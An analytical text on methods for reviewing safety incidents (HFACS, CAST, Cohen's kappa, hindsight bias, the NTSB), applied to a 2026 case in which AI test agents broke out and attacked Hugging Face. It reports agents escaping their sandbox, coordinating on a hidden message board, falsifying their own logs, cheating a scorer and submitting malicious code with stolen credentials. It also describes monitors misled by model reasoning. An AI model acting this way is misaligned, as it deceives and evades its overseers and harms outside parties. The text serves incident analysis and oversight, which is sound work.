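Take the benefits agency whose alert program emailed a manager who had left in the spring. The alert went out on a Friday, and the agency's AI agent kept suspending payments until Monday. To begin the review, staff copy the agent's logs, the email records and the alert program's settings before anyone repairs anything. They also keep the version of the agent that was running so that they can rerun it on the same claims.

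Repairing a system can conflict with preserving evidence of what went wrong. When OpenAI's responders found on 5 July 2026 that agents had taken over an internal software service, they took the service offline and, according to OpenAI, preserved its storage. Redwood Research reports that the replacement started empty, without the agents' message board. Neither account says whether anyone read the old messages before the tests resumed.

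The next step is to build a timeline that records both when each event happened and when each person learned of it. The agency's alert went out at 16:10 on Friday, but the first employee to hear about the problem was a caseworker at 08:40 on Monday. If the timeline gives only the first time, a reader will assume that the agency "knew" on Friday. The start of the timeline also tends to move earlier as a review goes on. OpenAI's timeline starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the service, 36 days before staff noticed the message board.

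The reviewers then list everyone who could have stopped the agent and what each could see. At the agency, the list might include the IT manager who kept the alert addresses, the supervisor who went home at five, and the supplier, whose screens showed the number of suspensions rising all weekend. Reviewers often forget people outside their own organisation.

With that list, they can work out which oversight function failed first. In this case it was observing, because the alert reached nobody. If a duty manager had read the alert and mistaken it for a computer fault, judging would have failed. If she had understood it but had no way to stop the agent, intervening would have failed. In either case, the same households would have missed their rent, but the agency would need a different repair.

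Reviewers next ask why each person's behaviour made sense to them at the time. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls this the local rationality principle, meaning that people do what seems reasonable given their knowledge, goals and focus of attention. The IT manager may have closed the departing manager's account the same day, as the security rules required, and no rule required him to check which alerts went there. It would have been a mistake to blame carelessness, and a reprimand would have done little to fix the problem.

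An automatic halt is a stronger recommendation than reminding staff to update the address list, because it does not rely on their memory. Many reviews recommend only reminders. Kellogg and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 reviews of serious events at an American academic hospital. About 55 per cent of the 731 proposed solutions were training, a change of process or the reinforcement of an existing policy, and several types of event kept recurring.

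Finally, somebody has to check that the change was made and that it works. The agency could send a false alert on a Friday evening three months later and time the response.

### Layered defences and HFACS

The British psychologist James Reason gave investigators a way to look for causes beyond the actions of the last person involved. In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, he described an organisation's safeguards as a series of layers, each with weaknesses. The layers are usually pictured as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. Reason distinguished active failures, errors by people close to the event, from latent conditions, which designers and managers create earlier and which may do no harm for years. At the agency, the missing weekend rota and the lack of an automatic halt were latent conditions long before the agent misbehaved.

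The Swiss cheese model does not specify which holes, or gaps in safeguards, a reviewer should look for. This is a weakness because after any accident, an analyst can pick out some gaps and arrange them into an explanation.

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to classify the failures that lead to accidents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, summarise its four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Each level has its own categories, so a safety office can classify hundreds of accidents and find patterns that a single review can't show, such as how often accidents involve poor supervision.

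Some decisions are hard to classify under HFACS. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious run need not stop, which would count as a decision error. But the decision to resume testing on 7 July could fit two categories under supervision. The managers failed to correct a known problem if they knew that the agents might try again, or planned an operation with too much risk if they thought the repair was sufficient. The public record does not establish what they knew, so two careful analysts could choose differently.

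### How far analysts agree

Simple percentages exaggerate how well analysts agree. Suppose two analysts each sort 100 causes into "individual" and "organisational", and each puts 80 in the first group. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

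If the analysts agree on 80 of the 100, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

The evidence is mixed on whether people using HFACS classify the same incident in the same way. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement, with better results after more training. Two of the three reviewers had created HFACS. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) studied the Australian military's version and found that air traffic controllers who classified the same incidents agreed too rarely for the results to be reliable.

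Results were better in a larger test by Ergai and colleagues (2016), in which 125 safety professionals classified 95 causes after a two-day course and gave reasonably consistent answers. However, the researchers had already picked the causes out of the accident reports. In a real review, someone must first decide what counts as a cause, which leaves much more room for disagreement. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared eight Swedish investigation manuals and found that each manual's assumptions about how accidents happen steered investigators towards certain causes.

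Agreement between analysts also does not prove that a finding is right. Two analysts with the same training may both overlook the manager who set the deadline. An organisation needs consistent categories to count causes across many incidents, but it may learn more about a single serious incident from the points on which its analysts disagree.

### CAST

Nancy Leveson's method for analysing accidents, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), uses the same kind of control structure as her method for finding hazards in advance. Following her *CAST Handbook* (2019), analysts gather the basic facts, map who directs whom, examine what each controller contributed to the accident, look for flaws in the structure as a whole, and design improvements.

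In CAST, a controller is any person or body that is supposed to keep the system within safe limits. For each controller, analysts record its responsibilities, what it did, what it believed about the system, and the circumstances that made its decision seem right. They then look across controllers at communication, changes over time, and how safety information travels. CAST does not end with a single root cause, which makes it harder for analysts to stop at the person nearest the accident.

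A CAST analysis takes longer than filling in HFACS categories. CAST also leaves analysts more freedom, so two teams may analyze the same incident differently, and far fewer studies have tested how much their analyses differ than have done so for HFACS. Underwood and Waterson (2014) applied three methods to a fatal train derailment at Grayrigg in England, including one based on Reason's layers and one based on Leveson's theory. They concluded that investigators could still do a respectable systems analysis with Reason's older model. That model would usually be enough for a small failure at a benefits agency.

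### A short CAST analysis of the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face suits CAST because no single controller had all the relevant information. The losses to prevent were intrusions into other organisations' systems and into OpenAI's own. The table covers four controllers up to when OpenAI recognised its part in the attack. It relies mainly on OpenAI's published account, and the reasons in the fifth column are inferences.

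| Controller | Duty | Information available | Decision | Likely reason | Missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call staff | Investigate alerts and advise whether to stop a run | On 27 June, an alert that they traced to a cyber test whose agents were using a message board | Advised that the run need not stop | Attack-like activity is normal in a cyber test, and no list of behaviours required a stop | Whether they knew of the May sighting, and whether they could have stopped the run themselves |
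| Research team | Design the tests and keep agents within their limits | The benchmark's creators thought that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets might be impossible to break in the intended way | From 7 July, launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days | They wanted to measure the most the models could do | The exact instructions to the agents, and whether this team had seen the message board in May |
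| Company leadership | Set stopping rules, direct monitoring and approve restarts | On 5 July, evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service | Had the service repaired and let testing resume on 7 July | The repair dealt with the weakness they knew about | Who approved the restart, on what evidence, and whether anyone objected |
| Outside authorities | Protect the public, with no clear right to hear about such tests | No known notice of the earlier warnings | Took no known action before the attack | The law set a high threshold for reports, and no inspector had access | Whether OpenAI told any authority privately about the events of 5 July |

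According to The Decoder, Hugging Face told the FBI about the attack before OpenAI understood its own role. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents were involved, so the FBI could not have used that report to get OpenAI to stop.

Comparing the rows reveals a problem that no single row shows. Staff passed the warnings along as facts about one run or one piece of software. The response leaders didn't know that agents kept looking for ways out and were helping each other do it, which they needed to know to decide whether to restart tens of thousands of agents. Retraining the on-call staff would have improved what happened in the first row, but it would not have given the leaders this information.

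OpenAI's earlier choice of what to monitor also mattered. The company had monitored models' written reasoning for some time, but says it focused on internal coding work rather than research workloads. It was therefore watching ordinary coding sessions more closely than tests in which it had switched off its usual safeguards. OpenAI does not explain this choice, though it may have had a sensible reason, such as the much larger number of employees who use coding agents.

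OpenAI's own table of key technical events gives a different picture of the incident. It follows the agents closely, often to the minute, and includes the rebuilding of the software service. But it omits the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, both of which OpenAI mentions in the main text. Anyone who worked only from the table would see agents defeating software and have little reason to ask what the managers were doing. Omitting the restart matters because it quickly led to trouble, with agents reaching the internet about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that METR and Redwood examined.

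### Frameworks for incidents with AI agents

HFACS and CAST both assume that the person at the controls is human, and investigators can interview a pilot. With an AI agent, they depend on what its developer kept. Ezell and colleagues adapt the older methods by sorting the causes of an agent's misbehaviour into three types:

- system factors, which come from the agent's development, such as its training data, the learning methods, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools;
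- contextual factors, which come from the particular use, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page;
- cognitive errors, which are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

The Hugging Face incident had all three. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which is a system factor. Many tasks were impossible, which is a contextual one. Forlini reports that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among the hardest 22 per cent. The agents also made a cognitive error. METR found that they could already produce the answers to their tasks within hours, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked.

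Early press accounts said the agents had stolen answers. Investigators could correct this only because OpenAI had kept the agents' reasoning and let outsiders read it. To help investigators, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers retain logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Public incident databases rarely contain any of this, because reporting to them is voluntary and the material is often sensitive.

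The right remedy for a bad action depends on why the model took it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on an AI alignment forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. The deletion looks the same whatever the reason. If the model was confused and wanted to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately evading oversight, it would probably find a way around the filter, and the developer would need much more expensive protection.

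Ezell and colleagues borrow from HFACS, but their three types have no separate place for supervision or management, which are two of the four HFACS levels. An investigator could fill in all three types for the Hugging Face incident and never mention the restart. The framework works better as one part of a CAST analysis, where analysts can use it to explain the agent's behaviour and also examine the people above the agent.

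METR published a list of questions for investigators in July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. According to The Decoder's summary, the first group covers what happened: which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second group covers causes: whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, and wanted outsiders to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data.

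This list covers the model's behaviour thoroughly. Its questions about safeguards and fixes touch on management, but none covers who decided to start or continue the work.

### What the 2026 reports examined

The table uses five of METR's questions, slightly reworded, and adds two about decisions by staff and managers. The column for Anthropic covers its reports on the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

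| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | Yes | Yes, mostly for 7 to 13 July | Yes | Yes |
| Why did they do it? | Partly | Yes, in detail | Partly; the analysis was still under way in August | Yes, with a revised answer in September |
| Had similar things happened before? | Yes, back to April | Outside the agreed scope | An audit of past tests was under way in August | Yes, after a search of about 481 million transcripts |
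| Which safeguards were missing or failed? | Yes | Outside the agreed scope, for the most part | Yes | Yes |
| Would the planned fixes work? | Tested its reasoning monitor against the incident | Outside the agreed scope | Described fixes without test results | Tested a new monitor, which missed one incident |
| What did staff decide as events unfolded? | Listed decisions but gave few reasons | Outside the agreed scope, apart from the restart date | Yes, from the alert onwards | Nobody at the company knew at the time |
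| Why had managers accepted the set-up? | One general sentence | Outside the agreed scope | Yes, briefly | Partly: the company had relied on its contractor |

OpenAI said its controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time", a description that could fit almost any decision. AISI was more specific, admitting that its judgement about internet access was out of date.

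AISI also described faults in its test design. In several runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. Staff had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving real people, because they had not thought this necessary. AISI noted that some agents misbehaved even when they had the right instructions, so the faulty prompt was only part of the explanation.

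In July, Anthropic described an operational failure. By September, it also blamed the models' reasoning, a cause that a review closed in July would have missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the later assessment, in which Anthropic still attributes the open connection to "a misconfiguration". The two explanations can both be true, because the misconfiguration concerns how the models reached the internet and the reasoning concerns what they did there.

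The behaviour's origins in training are still poorly explained. OpenAI discloses that the main model was in training while agents had an unintended message board and internet access, so it may have learned to look for both. METR and Redwood were not allowed to investigate this.

OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, so it may yet publish an account of its management decisions. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key technical findings, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees its safety practices, but neither has published an explanation of the restart. Singh argues that outside evaluators' remit needs to include company decisions, and judging by the table, this is the largest gap. AISI, which examined its own decisions most frankly, is a public body with no product to sell. It also planned a separate review by METR.

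### Hindsight and the first human error

Everyone who reviews the Hugging Face incident knows how it ended, which makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) measured this effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood, and 24 per cent thought it should. A second group had the same evidence about the risk but also learned that the city had not paid and that the flood had happened. In that group, 57 per cent found the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

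A review team can reduce the bias by giving a few outside experts the evidence in the order it arrived and having them write down what they would do before they see the next item. This works better for an obscure failure at a benefits agency than for a widely reported attack.

Reviewers also tend to stop too soon. Rasmussen, who described how organisations drift towards accidents, observed in 1990 that analysts trace an accident backwards until they reach a familiar kind of cause with a known cure. Human error is one such cause, and its known cures are training and dismissal. Reviewers can check this explanation by asking whether other competent people would have done the same. If four out of five colleagues would also have let the run continue on 27 June, replacing the person on call would change little.

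When a failure involves AI agents, reviewers may blame the agents because they are a familiar cause. Singh objects to the common description of the July attack as agents "going rogue" because it hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions. A review should examine the agents' reasoning, but if it stops there, it will recommend a better model and leave the managers and their restart procedure unchanged.

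Reviewers can also trace causes too far back. Competition between AI companies probably influenced OpenAI's schedule, but a review team cannot remove that competition. It is reasonable to stop at a decision that someone could realistically make differently next time.

### Unreliable records and unreliable analysts

Investigators of an AI incident may have to rely on records that the agents tried to falsify, a problem that most accident investigations don't face. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents worked hard to alter the records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scorer. METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found false entries in more than 7 per cent of them, which showed an agent running one command when it had actually run another. All the examples were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no sign that agents had succeeded in rewriting the main records afterwards,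 but it could not rule this out.

Agents could also have changed the message board's contents before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained wide control over its host system the day before. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do so.

The best protection is a record that the agents could not reach. Hugging Face used its own logs to count roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Investigators can compare such a record with the developer's. For future tests, a developer can send logs to separate storage where agents can add entries but not remove them.

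Even a genuine record of a model's reasoning can mislead reviewers. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the Anthropic monitor that accepted a model's claim that the internet was simulated flagged 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could not. Reviewers still need the reasoning to understand motives, as METR's findings about the scorer show, but they should probably judge the actions before reading it.

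METR also gave examples of errors by the AI agents it used to analyse the transcripts. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a case in which an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, but the summary did not make clear that this was malicious. METR asked another AI agent to check the summary, and that agent suggested that the summarising agent might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved.

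METR had people check the important passages and tested its reconstructed timings against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked whether the team could have used another company's model, which would have been less likely to share the attackers' outlook. A review team could also test its AI analysts by planting events in a copy of the logs, much as organisations test human reviewers by planting errors.

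### Blame, accountability and the NTSB

People tell investigators more if they won't lose their jobs for telling the truth. For this reason, the international rules for aviation investigations make prevention the only objective and exclude blame and liability. When Denmark gave air traffic controllers legal protection in 2001, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The extra reports gave investigators far more to learn from, though they don't prove that flying became safer.

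The objection is that someone may deserve blame. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the households pursued under Robodebt had a right to know who had hidden the legal advice. An inquiry that promised never to name anyone would have served them badly. Reason's answer was a "just culture", in which an organisation punishes recklessness and concealment but not honest mistakes. By that standard, the officials who misled the Ombudsman should face punishment, but the on-call staff of 27 June should not. Somebody still has to judge the less obvious cases, and employees will trust the arrangement only if that person has nothing to gain from finding a scapegoat.

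In transport, the United States separates accident investigation from regulation and punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine a company, withdraw a licence or write a regulation. Since 1975 it has been independent of the Department of Transportation, so it can criticise the department's own regulators. It can demand documents and testimony, and federal law keeps its reports on probable cause out of lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors, regulators and victims pursue their own cases. After the Tempe crash, this separation let the board criticise Uber and the state of Arizona even though prosecutors charged only the vehicle's operator.

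The NTSB also uses insiders but keeps control of the investigation. Manufacturers and airlines can join as "parties" and contribute engineers, but not lawyers or insurers, and the board's own staff write the analysis. Critics have long complained that this gives companies that expect to be sued an early view of the evidence and a chance to influence the findings. Still, the NTSB decides which questions to ask, while METR could not do so at OpenAI.

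The main weakness of an investigator without a regulator's powers is that others can ignore its advice. After a 1969 collision in Darien, Connecticut, the NTSB began calling for technology that automatically stops trains. Congress required it on many lines only in 2008, after another fatal crash, and railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. A regulator could have acted sooner, but an investigator with a regulator's powers would have had to judge its own past decisions.

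The closest thing to a compulsory inquiry into the Hugging Face incident has been political. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and its response, with answers due by 1 October. A senator can ask about the restart, but a company facing lawsuits has good reason to have its lawyers write the answers.

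An NTSB for AI would need the authority to have a model behind an incident preserved and to run it in a secure place, powers the NTSB itself has never required. Aircraft investigators can usually recover the wreckage and test an identical part. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the attack. This was a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it also prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would do the same thing again.
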